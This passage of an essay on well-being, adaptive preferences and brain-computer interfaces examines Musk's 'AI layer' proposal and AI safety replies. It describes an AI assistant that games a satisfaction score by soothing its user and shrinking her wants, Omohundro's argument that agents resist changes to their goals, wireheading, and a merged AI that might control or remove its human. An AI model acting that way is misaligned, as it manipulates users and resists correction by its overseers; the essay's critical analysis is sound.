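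The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of participants refused to plug in when Dan Weijers tested the 1974 version, and 71 per cent refused in a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Weijers also found 28 scholars who had written that the example refutes the theory that only experiences matter to well-being. If those scholars are right, a person's satisfaction signal could be perfect while their life was going badly.

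Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's example in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should now want to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent wanted to leave, and concludes that people mostly prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

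De Brigard wrote three versions and gave each to 24 students. The 13 per cent comes from the version in which the real life outside was that of a prisoner in a maximum security jail. When the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to leave, and when it was not described, 54 per cent did. One would expect more to leave if people valued reality as much as refusals of the original machine suggest. But with only 24 people, a result of one half is compatible with a true share of about 30 to 70 per cent. Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving also means losing everyone one knows. Grief at that prospect is different from a bias toward the familiar.

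Weijers separated some of these influences. He asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had enjoyed that half more. The machine was chosen by 55 per cent, about 40 percentage points more than under Nozick's wording. He attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions in the story, 12 to choosing for someone else, and only 12 to weakening the pull of the status quo. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends the role of status quo bias, along with risk aversion. The evidence supports a modest version of his claim, in which attachment to one's present life explains part of the refusal, but many people would still give up a pleasant illusion.

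Hindriks and Douven also tested a pill that gives the same pleasure without changing what a person perceives. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate thought experiment, because someone who takes the pill still lives in the real world and gives up only feelings that fit the situation. An AI layer that soothes its user is closer to the pill than to the machine. Ruth knows that she has quarrelled with her friend and knows where the choir meets, but she doesn't mind. So Nozick's example gives less reason to object to her case than it may seem to, and about half the people in this study might see nothing wrong with it.

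Status quo bias could skew a company's checks on how its users are doing. If the company asked Ruth in December whether she would go back to her January life, it would be asking a form of De Brigard's question, and she would have some tendency to say no even if the assistant had harmed her. In January, she would also have had some tendency to refuse a change that was good for her.

### Wants that shrink to fit

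In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described a different way contentment can mislead. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In what Elster called adaptive preference formation, a person who cannot have something stops wanting it, without deciding to, because the frustration is unpleasant. He aimed the argument at utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much satisfaction as possible. If people want little because little is available to them, a society that offers them almost nothing will rate well when judged by how far their wants are satisfied.

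Adjusting to one's limits can also be wise, and Elster did not object to all of it. He contrasted adaptation with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires. A man who loses the use of his legs and works at caring about chess instead of football has planned his character in this way, and nobody should call his love of chess inauthentic. The fox, by contrast, changes his mind without noticing. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and come to prefer the country will normally keep that preference when a flat in the city becomes available, whereas preferences that merely adapted tend to reverse when the options change.

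That suggests a way to test Ruth's indifference. Suppose the choir writes in December to offer her a place. If her interest comes back, her indifference was probably an adaptation to evenings without singing. If she reads the letter, remembers the rehearsals clearly and still prefers to stay at home, her indifference looks more like learning. Like switching off Mr. B.'s stimulator, this test can miss a change that has become permanent. If Ruth had asked in January for help caring less about the quarrel, she would have been planning her own character, using the assistant as a tool.

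The grapes were out of reach before the fox stopped wanting them, but the choir became unavailable to Ruth only after she had lost interest. Her wants shrank to fit what the assistant was good at providing. Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects want what suited the rulers, even if the rulers benefited from their subjects' resignation. A company that adjusts its software every week based on users' answers doesn't need that skill, because the adjustments keep whatever makes the answers more favorable, including lowered wants.

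### Why an agent would guard its goals

Some AI theorists expected advanced machines to guard their goals far more carefully than people, who can lose desires without noticing. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is to protect their own goals.

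Omohundro set out the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture. A system chooses actions by how well they serve its present goals. Changing those goals is an action it can take, and one with unusually large consequences because it affects everything the system does afterwards. If a book-loving agent lets an arsonist give it the goal of burning books, it will later destroy what it now wants to preserve. That outcome is terrible by its present goal, so the agent will avoid the change. According to Church Times, Omohundro called such a change a "fate worse than death" in the written version.

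Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might delete parts of its goals to save memory. It might add a desire for revenge, and show that it had done so, to deter an enemy. Or it might have a goal about its own goals, such as maximising the time its stored measure of value stands at zero, which it would best achieve by changing that measure. He dismissed this last kind of goal as obscure and probably not one anyone would want to build. Yet Frankfurt had treated goals about one's own goals as central to being a person. Someone who wants to become less jealous has such a goal and, by Omohundro's own reasoning, should welcome a change to their jealous desires.

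His argument therefore applies only partly to people, because he assumes an agent that knows its goals and can foresee what will alter them. Ruth had no list of her aims in January and could not have predicted how a year of soothing would affect them. She might have resisted if someone had shown her what she would be like by December. The assistant's score, by contrast, is written down on a company server. When a person's aims are vague and the system's target is explicit, any change that brings them into line is likely to be in the person's aims, even if the system has no drive to protect itself.

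The choice of target also matters. Omohundro discussed "wireheading", a name that comes from the rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation. If a chess robot's designers tell it to maximize an internal counter of games won, it can raise the counter without playing. Omohundro thought that a robot given the goal of actually winning games would have no reason to cheat. A layer that aims for good answers in the evening is like the robot with the counter. Giving it the real goal instead is harder than in chess, because nobody has written down what would count as success for Ruth.

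### The Gandhi pill

An agent can guard its goals against one large change and still lose them through small ones. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with an imaginary Gandhi, who is offered a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he now wants people to live and can foresee what he would do. He is then offered a million dollars for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism would still not kill anyone, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi accepts. He can take the same offer again as often as he likes.

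Suppose the original Gandhi decides that 95 per cent is as low as he can safely go. He plans to take five pills for $5 million. But after the fifth pill, the Gandhi deciding about the sixth has 95 per cent of the original reluctance. He cares a little less about pacifism and regards 90 per cent as acceptable. Suppose every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to five points below himself, but no lower.

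| Who decides | Pills he agrees to | Reluctance afterwards | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gandhi | 5 | 95% | $5 million |
| 95% Gandhi | 5 more | 90% | $10 million |
| 90% Gandhi | 5 more | 85% | $15 million |
| 50% Gandhi | 5 more | 45% | $55 million |
| 5% Gandhi | 5 more | 0% | $100 million |

After twenty rounds and a hundred pills, Gandhi is the murderer he had first refused to become. Nobody deceived him, and he never accepted a change that alarmed him at the time. He judged each change by the values he held at that point, which the earlier pills had already altered.

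A Gandhi who foresees all this might refuse the first pill, but then he gives up a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly matters. Alexander instead proposes a "Schelling fence", named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on one option because it stands out. Gandhi picks a line, here 95 per cent, and binds himself to it before he starts. He could swear an oath, or give a friend his most valuable possessions with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The line may be arbitrary, but if Gandhi crosses it after committing to it, he loses his only firm stopping place.

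This works only if the later Gandhi would lose more than he would gain by taking more pills. If he is willing to take five more for $5 million, the threat of losing possessions he values at $1 million won't stop him. The friend must also refuse new instructions, because the 95 per cent Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90. Portenoy's patient had a similar change of mind when she asked for limits on her dial and then demanded the dial back.

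The pills are a simplified case in two ways that matter for an AI layer. Each pill is labeled with its exact effect, but nobody told Ruth how much less she cared about the choir after a week of soothing. Gandhi's values change only when he takes a pill, while people's values also change with age and experience. Alexander's second example involves no pills. A man playing a computer game means to stop at midnight but keeps allowing himself ten more minutes, and he is still playing at sunrise. He would have done better to treat midnight as the only limit worth keeping.

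Fences for Ruth would therefore have to depend on things that somebody can observe. In January, she could ask the assistant never to suggest skipping a rehearsal, and to tell her sister if she misses three in a row. Such rules are crude and might misfire in a month when she has influenza. A more serious objection is that a fence protects bad values as firmly as good ones. If a young man binds himself to his father's prejudices and later learns better, the fence will make those prejudices harder to abandon.

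### Altering one part of a mind

Gandhi's pill changes only one trait, by exactly 1 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that anything could change a human mind so precisely. In an essay from January 2009, he argued that evolution shaped each part of the brain to work with all the others in their usual form. An enlarged frontal cortex, for example, would send signals that the rest of the brain never had to handle. Even if one such change did no harm, that would give little assurance that a second would be safe, or a fifth combined with the previous four.

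The next day, Yudkowsky's *Changing Emotions* (2009) applied the point to feelings. He favoured a future in which people can acquire new emotions, but thought enthusiasts underestimated the danger of getting there. His example was a man on a mailing list who had talked of making a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself. Such a copy is easy to describe, but making it would mean deciding, for every sex-related trait in the brain, what the copy's corresponding trait should be and whether the result was still the same person. Yudkowsky recommended making such changes slowly, conservatively and with the help of an intelligence far greater than ours.

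One reader replied that none of this is specific to emotions, since a psychotic break can also leave people not wanting to change back, and that refusing every change that might affect identity would have terrible consequences of its own. The reply is reasonable but limited. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect side effects, but it doesn't show how large or common they will be.

The medical evidence described earlier supports him to about that extent. Dopamine agonists make some Parkinson's patients gamble, and Mr. B.'s treatment for obsessions apparently gave him a taste for Johnny Cash's music. In both cases, treating one problem changed desires that had no obvious connection to it. But most patients on agonists in Weintraub's survey had none of the compulsions he asked about, and brains evidently keep working despite many kinds of injuries and drugs. The argument is strongest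 for implants that stimulate the brain. A chat assistant works through conversation, which human minds evolved to handle, though not with a partner that never tires and adapts to the listener.

### Serving the wishes a person would have

If a person's present wants are unreliable and changing them is risky, an AI might instead serve the wants the person would have under better conditions. Yudkowsky proposed something like this for humanity as a whole in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). He suggested that a powerful AI should act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

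His simplest example involves two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B contradicts his request but gets him what he wants. This case is easy because Fred is missing only one fact and would agree as soon as he learned it. Ruth's case is harder because an AI that tried to work out what she would want if she knew more would have to decide whether to start from her wishes in January or in December, and which experiences she should have along the way. Depending on those choices, she might become a singer or a contented recluse.

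In 2013 Stuart Armstrong objected in "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death" that a person could approve of every step in a series of improvements to their own values and still end up with values they now find horrifying. The case resembles the Gandhi pill, except that the person accepts each change for wisdom instead of money. A defender of extrapolation can reply that the first self's horror may be a mistake, as a slaveholder's horror at abolition would have been. That is possible, but then the person's approval can't justify the result, and the defender needs another reason to think the last self is right.

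*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a recent essay on enhancing people by connecting their brains to computers, adds that any extrapolation of a person's values alters them. For example, we might try to work out what people would want had they grown up without war, but their values would differ from ours wherever the experience of war has shaped ours. Removing whatever makes people respond to war in that way would also be an alteration. The essay still favours a long period of reflection with as little cultural editing as possible. We can still ask what Ruth would want if she knew how the company scores its assistant, but the objection counts against treating the answer as hers when the calculation goes far beyond anything she could recognise.

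L. A. Paul questioned whether people can do even a short calculation of this kind for themselves. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she considered choices that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her examples include becoming a vampire and having a first child. Paul argued that people facing such a choice cannot follow the usual advice to imagine each outcome and pick the one they prefer, because they cannot imagine what the experience will be like and their present preferences are not the ones they will have afterwards. Even if every vampire is delighted with the change, that does not help someone decide, since becoming a vampire may be what makes it delightful. She suggested that people choose partly on whether they want to discover who they would become.

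Richard Pettigrew answered in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that such choices can still be rational. People who cannot imagine an outcome can use evidence from others who have lived through it to estimate how much they would come to value it. To deal with the change in values, he proposed combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. AI researchers later developed their own mathematical models of the conflict between such selves, but a small example shows how much the result depends on the weights.

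Suppose Ruth in January rates a year with the choir at 8 and a year without it at 3. If she stays, her later self will rate the year at 6, because rehearsals are tiring. If she leaves and the assistant soothes her, her later self will rate the year at 10. If both selves count equally, staying scores 7 and leaving scores 6.5. If the later self counts twice as much, staying scores about 6.7 and leaving about 7.7. The change in weighting alone makes leaving the better choice, since Ruth's life and both selves' opinions of it are the same. Pettigrew allows people to give more weight to selves with whom they feel closely connected, which would protect the January Ruth somewhat. But a system that can produce a very satisfied later self can raise the 10, so anyone who counts later satisfaction has to decide whether satisfaction produced to raise the rating should count in full.

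### Guarding one's values from the inside

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* takes a more hopeful view of how enhancement would affect a person's values. It argues that people can control how their own values drift much better than a laboratory can control the values of a future AI, because people have access to their own minds, and that "value stability scales with introspection". Most people never seriously try to guide their values and know little about how reward works in the brain. On this view, the values of someone whose intelligence and introspection improved together would drift less. To preserve introspection, the paper proposes that the computer part translate its activity back into natural brain signals every few steps.

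The claim has some merit. An enhanced person starts with human values, while developers have to put values into an AI from outside. Omohundro's reasoning also applies better to someone who understands their own aims and can foresee what would change them. Such a person could anticipate a series of Gandhi pills and commit to a limit before it was too late.

The author uses "value stability" narrowly, to mean roughly the tendency to take one decisive action that secures a long period of reflection for humanity and then leave culture mostly alone. A person could meet that definition and still stop loving their husband. The author also lists several doubts: ordinary people handle new power badly, people with depression want to enjoy things again and don't know how, and a tendency to feel less empathy for outsiders could survive enhancement without disabling anyone. As safeguards, the author suggests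 selecting people with long records of helping others and enhancing them in groups, so that no single person's oddities dominate.

The evidence from addiction and brain stimulation raises problems for the claim. The cocaine users with the two buttons got no warning from introspection, and neither did the patients on dopamine agonists who took the urge to gamble as their own, although better introspection might have helped. Portenoy's patient, by contrast, knew what the stimulator was doing to her but could not act on that knowledge while the current was on. Self-knowledge can help people notice drift, but it cannot by itself make them care about it, and someone who introspects during an enhancement may be judging by standards that are themselves changing.

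None of this proves that enhanced people would drift. The patients had damaged or artificially stimulated reward systems and no new ability to examine themselves, and the essay describes no experiment on anyone who had such an ability. The case for drift is strongest when a change acts directly on motivation, proceeds in small steps and leaves the changed person as the only judge, and it is weaker when the person can stop, compare themselves before and after, and undo the change.

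One commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests a way to provide for that. Before each modification, a mind running on a computer would make a copy of itself to examine the new version and undo the change if necessary. Ruth cannot copy herself, but she could write down in January what she cares about and give a friend the authority to suspend the assistant. The commenter notes that the method works much better if the modified mind stays honest with its examiner, and thinks that some version of the person must be able to revise the arrangement, since otherwise it will eventually become "a stupid broken formality". If the modified version holds that power, it can change the arrangement, just as the 95 per cent Gandhi can give his friend new instructions.

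## 2017 to 2024: the proposal to add an AI layer to the brain

Elon Musk wanted to connect brains to computers because he expected people to share the world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. He had tried for years to persuade politicians to slow AI down or regulate it, but believed he had failed, and joining people to AI was his alternative. Robert Long's *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) quotes a 2016 interview in which Musk said that if merging with AI became widespread, "we solve the control problem", because "we are the AI collectively". Over the next eight years he explained what he meant, and emotion became central to his explanation.

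### A third layer

Tim Urban gave the fullest account of the idea in 2017, in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, after long conversations with Musk and the Neuralink team. He used the neurologist Paul MacLean's model, in which the brain evolved in three stages: a reptilian brain that keeps the body running, a limbic system for emotion, and a cortex for thought. Urban leaves out the reptilian brain because it works mostly outside our awareness, so he counts the limbic system as the first layer and the cortex as the second. Musk calls the AI that would be added to them a "digital tertiary layer".

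Musk told Urban that people already have a weak version of this layer in their phones and laptops, and that leaving a phone behind feels like losing a limb. An implant would bring the layer inside the skull and speed up the connection. Musk also expected people to experience the AI as part of themselves. Urban explains that hungry people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Similarly, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it, and arguing with the layer would feel like thinking.

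Ruth can now tell which sentences come from her phone, but if Musk is right about how the layer would feel, she would lose that protection. If the assistant's suggestion to skip a rehearsal felt like her own reluctance, she would have no reason to ask where it came from. Urban mentions a similar danger, that a hacker could make people want something terrible without their ever finding out, and he expects a "brain security" industry to fight it. But a layer working exactly as its makers intended could have the same effect.

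In a September 2018 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, transcribed by The Singju Post (2018), Musk described the internet as a projection of people's drives, including hate and fear. He said that online services are more successful the more "limbic resonance" they achieve: "The more limbic resonance, the more engagement." Shortly afterwards he described the best outcome for humanity as an AI layer added to a brain whose cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system". He did not connect the two remarks. He later said that Instagram can make people "quite sad" because they compare themselves with others who seem happier. He had therefore described a technology that engages the limbic system very well and leaves some of its users worse off.

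Musk made the comparison more explicit in 2019, in the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said the human brain is like "a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it", and although one would expect the smart part to be in control, "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". Because the two work together well, he saw "room for optimism" that a digital layer far more intelligent than the cortex might coexist with both. When Fridman asked whether people could merge with improving AI systems, Musk put the chance at "above zero percent".

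On his podcast in 2024, Lex Fridman asked Musk what use a superintelligent species would have for humans. Musk suggested that they could be a "source of will". On this view, the cortex works out how to get what the limbic system wants, phones and computers help, and a benign AI would also try to make the limbic system happy. Fridman objected that human will is more complicated, because people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk replied that the desire for power is limbic too, and that not everybody wants to relieve suffering. But he accepted that people have "higher level goals", such as his own interest in understanding the universe. An AI that tried to please only the limbic system would not take such goals into account.

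### The bandwidth argument

Musk argues for an implant rather than a better phone because of the speed of communication. In 2024 he estimated that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (roughly, words) in one. An AI might communicate at trillions of bits per second, and he said that talking with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for it. He told Urban that a slow connection would leave the AI to act independently of people, and that an AI separate from people would be more likely to turn against them.

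His estimate is a little low, because a word carries more than one bit. At ten bits per word, someone who spoke 16,000 words in a day would average about 2 bits per second. That correction is negligible next to a trillion bits per second, but the speed of thought matters. Urban reproduces a graph in which the neuroscientist Moran Cerf puts human thinking at 30 bits per second. If that is roughly right, a terabit machine would still be about 33 billion times faster than its user, even if an implant transmitted every thought as it occurred. Urban raised a similar doubt with Musk, who answered that a faster connection would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct".

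The hardware may also take longer than Musk hoped. In 2024 he said Neuralink might reach a million bits per second in five years. Urban's essay cites research by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, who found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that pace, which is much slower than the one Musk hoped for, scientists wouldn't be able to record a million neurons at once until the end of the century.

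His own description of the brain is another reason to doubt that speed is what matters. In 2019 he said that the limbic system does not understand what the cortex is doing and just signals that it is hungry, tired or angry. These messages are crude, but he believes they are enough to steer the cortex. If so, the cortex works for the limbic system because the messages set its goals, not because the connection is fast. A fast connection would not make an AI depend on its user in the same way.

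More bandwidth could also increase the person's influence on the AI or the AI's influence on the person. Musk complains mainly about output, since people now type with two thumbs, and someone who could send more could correct an AI more often and in more detail. But an implant that writes to the brain also gives the AI a new way to affect the person. Musk himself said that slow speech has an advantage, because people who must compress a thought into a few words have to work out what is most important in it. When Ruth drafts an awkward message to her friend, she has to decide what she wants to say. If an AI layer picked up her irritation and sent it at once, she might never make that decision.

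### Whether a smarter layer would serve people

Musk never set his comparison out as a formal argument, but it has roughly this structure:

1. The limbic system supplies a person's wants, and the cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system.
2. The cortex nevertheless works to satisfy the limbic system, and the two coexist well.
3. An AI layer with a fast enough connection would stand to the cortex as the cortex stands to the limbic system.
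4. So an AI layer far more intelligent than people could work to satisfy them and coexist with them.

The conclusion is only that this could happen, and there is some support for it. If simple drives direct sophisticated planning in the brain, then the more intelligent of two connected systems need not end up in charge, though it is natural to assume that it must.

The second premise is open to question, because people diet, take vows of celibacy and go on hunger strike. Musk could reply that another limbic drive, such as a desire for status, wins in these cases. But if every motive that wins counts as limbic, the premise is true by definition and we can't use it to predict how an AI would behave.

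Urban also describes the relationship between the cortex and the limbic system very differently. He calls gaining control over the limbic system "the definition of maturity" and says the limbic system is a poor guide to what is good for us because it evolved for life in a tribe 50,000 years ago. An AI layer with the same relationship to people would treat many of their wants as mistakes and try to overrule them. Ramez Naam, a novelist Urban interviewed, imagines telling such an interface to "Turn down the sugar cravings". A person who gives that instruction is planning their own character, in Elster's sense, but they would not be if the layer made the same change unasked because they seemed unhappy about their weight.

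Musk says he has never met anyone who wanted to delete either part, and he takes this as evidence that the two work well together. But everyone he might ask already has both, and De Brigard's experiments suggested that people tend to favour the life they already have. For the same reason, Ruth might be just as unwilling in December to delete her assistant.

The third premise has the least support. The cortex and the limbic system grow together in one body, and if the cortex makes plans that kill the body, it dies too. Evolution removed arrangements in which the parts worked against each other badly enough to prevent reproduction. An AI layer has no such history with its user. Its developers train it elsewhere, for purposes that may include their own income, and it can keep running after the user dies. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021),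 calls the comparison "leaky" because the limbic system is a poor model of a more intelligent optimiser with different goals. This wording reverses the roles, since the cortex is the more intelligent part in Musk's picture, but the objection also applies to the cortex, because nothing suggests that it is a separate agent with its own aims that has agreed to serve someone else's.

### Satisfying the signal and dropping its purpose

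Even an AI layer that reliably made the limbic system happy might not serve the person, as Musk's favourite example shows. In both conversations with Fridman, he marvelled at how much thought people put into having sex without procreation, which he said they do "because it makes the limbic system happy". Sexual desire evolved because it led our ancestors to have children. People later used the cortex to invent contraception, which lets them have the pleasure without the children. Musk tells this story to show how much of the cortex's effort goes to satisfying the limbic system, but it equally shows that a more intelligent layer can satisfy a desire without achieving what the desire evolved for.

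Contraception has been good for people, who have no duty to reproduce just because evolution shaped their desires that way. The example becomes worrying when the person is in evolution's position. If an AI layer satisfies a person without the friendships, work and health that their satisfaction used to track, that person is worse off.

Separating a pleasure from its purpose need not cause harm if someone serves that purpose another way. Cerf told Urban that a brain interface might let people enjoy the experience of chocolate cake while their bodies received nutrition tailored to their genes. He expected this to free diets from "the tyranny of desire". His plan could work because nutritionists know a good deal about what food does for the body.

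Loneliness is harder to separate in this way. An essay in Asterisk describes research from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. When a mouse is alone, these circuits produce an unpleasant state that drives it to seek company. Suppose an implant could switch off the equivalent feeling in Ruth. She would be comfortable at home, but she would lose part of what might have sent her back to the choir. To replace everything the feeling did for her, the implant's designers would need to know everything that company does for people, which nobody fully knows.

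### What remains without the layered brain

Neuroscientists have a more basic objection to Musk's picture. MacLean believed that the brain contains three semi-independent brains, each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, the evidence contradicts him. For example, he assigned the basal ganglia to the reptilian brain, but they already existed in the earliest jawed fish. McGill University's *you do not have lizard brain* says the astronomer Carl Sagan helped popularize MacLean's idea.

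In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) reject the beliefs that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones and that these additions gave animals more complex psychological functions. They write that neurobiologists abandoned this account long ago, although introductory psychology textbooks still repeat it. Musk's version also differs from MacLean's. In 2024, Musk said that reptiles have the limbic elements, but in MacLean's scheme the limbic system first appeared in mammals.

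The objection matters because Musk's optimism about his proposal depends partly on a precedent, in which evolution added an intelligent cortex to a simpler brain and the cortex served that brain. According to Cesario and colleagues, this never happened. A simpler part of the brain may still direct a more flexible part, but the two developed together.

In a proposal explained in Asterisk, Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, regardless of the order in which its parts evolved. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains largely fixed rules that determine what the learning subsystem finds rewarding. The boundary differs from the one in Urban's essay, which counts the hippocampus,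 a structure important for memory, as limbic. Byrnes assigns it to the learning subsystem.

On this theory, the steering subsystem rewards things that usually lead to survival and reproduction, such as food, warmth, play and company, rather than those outcomes themselves, because an animal that dies can no longer learn. It also has to respond to ideas that evolution could not specify in advance. For example, someone who makes an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels shame, although nothing in the hypothalamus represents scientists. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react to a given thought, which allows a learned idea to trigger an innate response. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits.

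Some findings fit the theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put detailed instructions. But *Asterisk* calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

If Byrnes is broadly right, Musk's first two premises are true in a modified form, since something relatively simple does direct something much more capable. But the step to an AI layer becomes harder to justify. The steering subsystem shapes the learner from birth, whereas a company would train an AI layer before the user started using it. The theory also describes many separate signals, so "making the limbic system happy" is not one target. A layer could raise a single overall reading of contentment while its user became less curious or stopped missing people.

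The steering subsystem also has senses of its own. The superior colliculus detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene, so the steering subsystem does not judge the learner only by information the learner controls. People with an AI layer would likewise need information about their lives that the AI did not select. Ruth gets some when her fellow singers ask why she has stopped coming.

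### Replies from AI safety researchers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed brain interfaces before Neuralink existed. Long calls its discussion the most extensive in the AI safety literature and says Bostrom doubted that people with interfaces could compete with AI that had no human part. niplav points out that Bostrom's chapter is about whether interfaces could lead to superintelligence, not whether the result would share human goals. The chapter therefore weakens Musk's hope that merged humans could keep up with AI, but leaves open whether an AI layer would serve its user.

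Niplav addresses that second question, complaining that nobody has explained in detail what merging would mean and that most proposals come down to faster interaction between a person and a computer. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers, inspect its internal workings and correct it. A brain interface might let them do these things twice as fast, but that advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. If people have no method that makes an AI safe at normal speed, working faster will not make it much safer.

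Merging is also safe only if the AI already shares its user's goals, in which case merging adds little protection. If the AI has different goals, the user might interfere with its plans, and Niplav argues that such an AI would have a reason to remove the human from the partnership. This is close to Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals from change.

An AI that could write to the brain might not need to remove the person, because it could try to control them instead. Niplav thinks people would have little defence against this. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them through speech, but nothing in their history prepared their nerve cells for an intelligent opponent. An interface that only reads the brain would avoid this danger, though the AI could still use it to learn about the user's psychology more quickly.

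Merging with AI would do more than speed up interaction, because an implant, unlike a keyboard, can stimulate the brain. On niplav's analysis, this gives the AI a new way to control people without giving people a new way to control the AI. Niplav disclaims expertise in neuroscience and AI safety. After collecting the arguments on each side, niplav valued research on interfaces about one and a half times as highly as before, but still found other approaches more promising, particularly research into how AI systems work internally.

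Long separates merging from two other uses of brain interfaces. One is enhancement, in which an interface makes people more intelligent or gives them new senses. The other is what he calls alignment aid, in which researchers would record people's brain activity and use it to teach AI systems what humans value. Alignment aid requires only reading from the brain, and Long thinks it might be possible with equipment worn outside the skull. Most of the ideas came from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

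Alignment aid could improve on the evening question that Ruth's assistant asks. A commenter on Long's essay suggests that brain data might show separate reactions to the same answer, such as 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for embarrassment and 7 for amusement. Ruth says she feels fine, but a recording might also show a moment of longing when someone mentions the choir. Long says that researchers would first have to learn which brain signals correspond to which feelings, and that asking people for more detailed ratings might work as well. More detailed data would not change what the company does with it. If developers trained the assistant to raise the approval reading, it could still learn to soothe her, with better information about how to do so. Another commenter says that brain data could make current AI designs do things people don't want, and asks for methods with a good argument that more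 data will improve the outcome.

### The best case for the proposal

Musk would probably say that these objections compare merging with an unavailable ideal. He assumes that someone will build superintelligent AI whatever he does. If so, the alternatives to merging are an AI that belongs to a small group or one that belongs to nobody, and most people would have little say in either case. If billions of people each had an AI extension, he told Rogan, the future would follow "the sum of human will". Urban adds that no single person could easily dominate, because everyone else would have similar powers.

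A close connection might also make an AI easier to supervise. Niplav allows that a person with an interface could perhaps follow an AI's reasoning in real time and notice an undesirable plan before the AI acted on it. The merger need not involve surgery. Long quotes an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who also considers a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and writes that it could mean electrodes in the brain or people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

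This is a serious case for spreading access to AI widely, but a weaker one for putting AI close to people's feelings, because the sum of human will protects people only if their wills are their own. Suppose a million people are evenly divided before a vote. If their AI layers make occasional mistakes in random directions, the mistakes will mostly cancel out. But if all the layers come from one company and move 2% of the million from one side to the other, the vote will be 520,000 to 480,000. The company will have decided the outcome even though every vote was sincere. Spreading AI among billions of people therefore spreads power only if the layers do not all push their users the same way.

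### An AI that answers to human feeling

A more developed version of the proposal appeared in 2026 in the post *Alignment as Neural Integration*. Musk had observed that the cortex serves the limbic system and hoped that AI would serve it too. The post treats this relationship as something engineers would have to build, and proposes AI that remains accountable to human emotion while it forms its plans, not only when its finished output is checked.

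The argument starts from Antonio Damasio's research on people with damage to a part of the frontal cortex that brings emotional signals into reasoning. These patients can still analyse their options but make very poor decisions in real life, because they lack a sense of which outcomes matter. The post suggests that AI systems resemble these patients, since they reason fluently and can describe emotions without anything at stake. It recommends that human values shape all of an AI's internal processing, just as feelings influence even which options a person considers.

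The post also follows a blog post by Tomer Barak in explaining how the brain connects feeling and reasoning. It describes the anterior cingulate cortex as a region that detects conflicts between a person's plans and what they care about. A chat window only passes messages back and forth. A better interface would keep a lasting record of the user's values and earlier positions, and compare the AI's suggestions with it. For Ruth, that could mean a layer that stores what she said in January about singing and, in October, points out the conflict before suggesting another evening at home.

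This is better than aiming to make the limbic system happy, because it gives the earlier Ruth some standing. The post also warns of the danger in her case, that a powerful reasoning layer could gradually redirect a person "toward easily measured proxies". It acknowledges that its description of limbic and cortical layers is a simplification, since neuroscience has substantially revised MacLean's model.

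Its call for "preserving limbic authority" is more doubtful. The Parkinson's patients who began to gamble while taking dopamine drugs were harmed by acting on strong motivational signals. A record of the person's earlier positions would help in such cases, but it would do so by limiting the authority of their current feelings.

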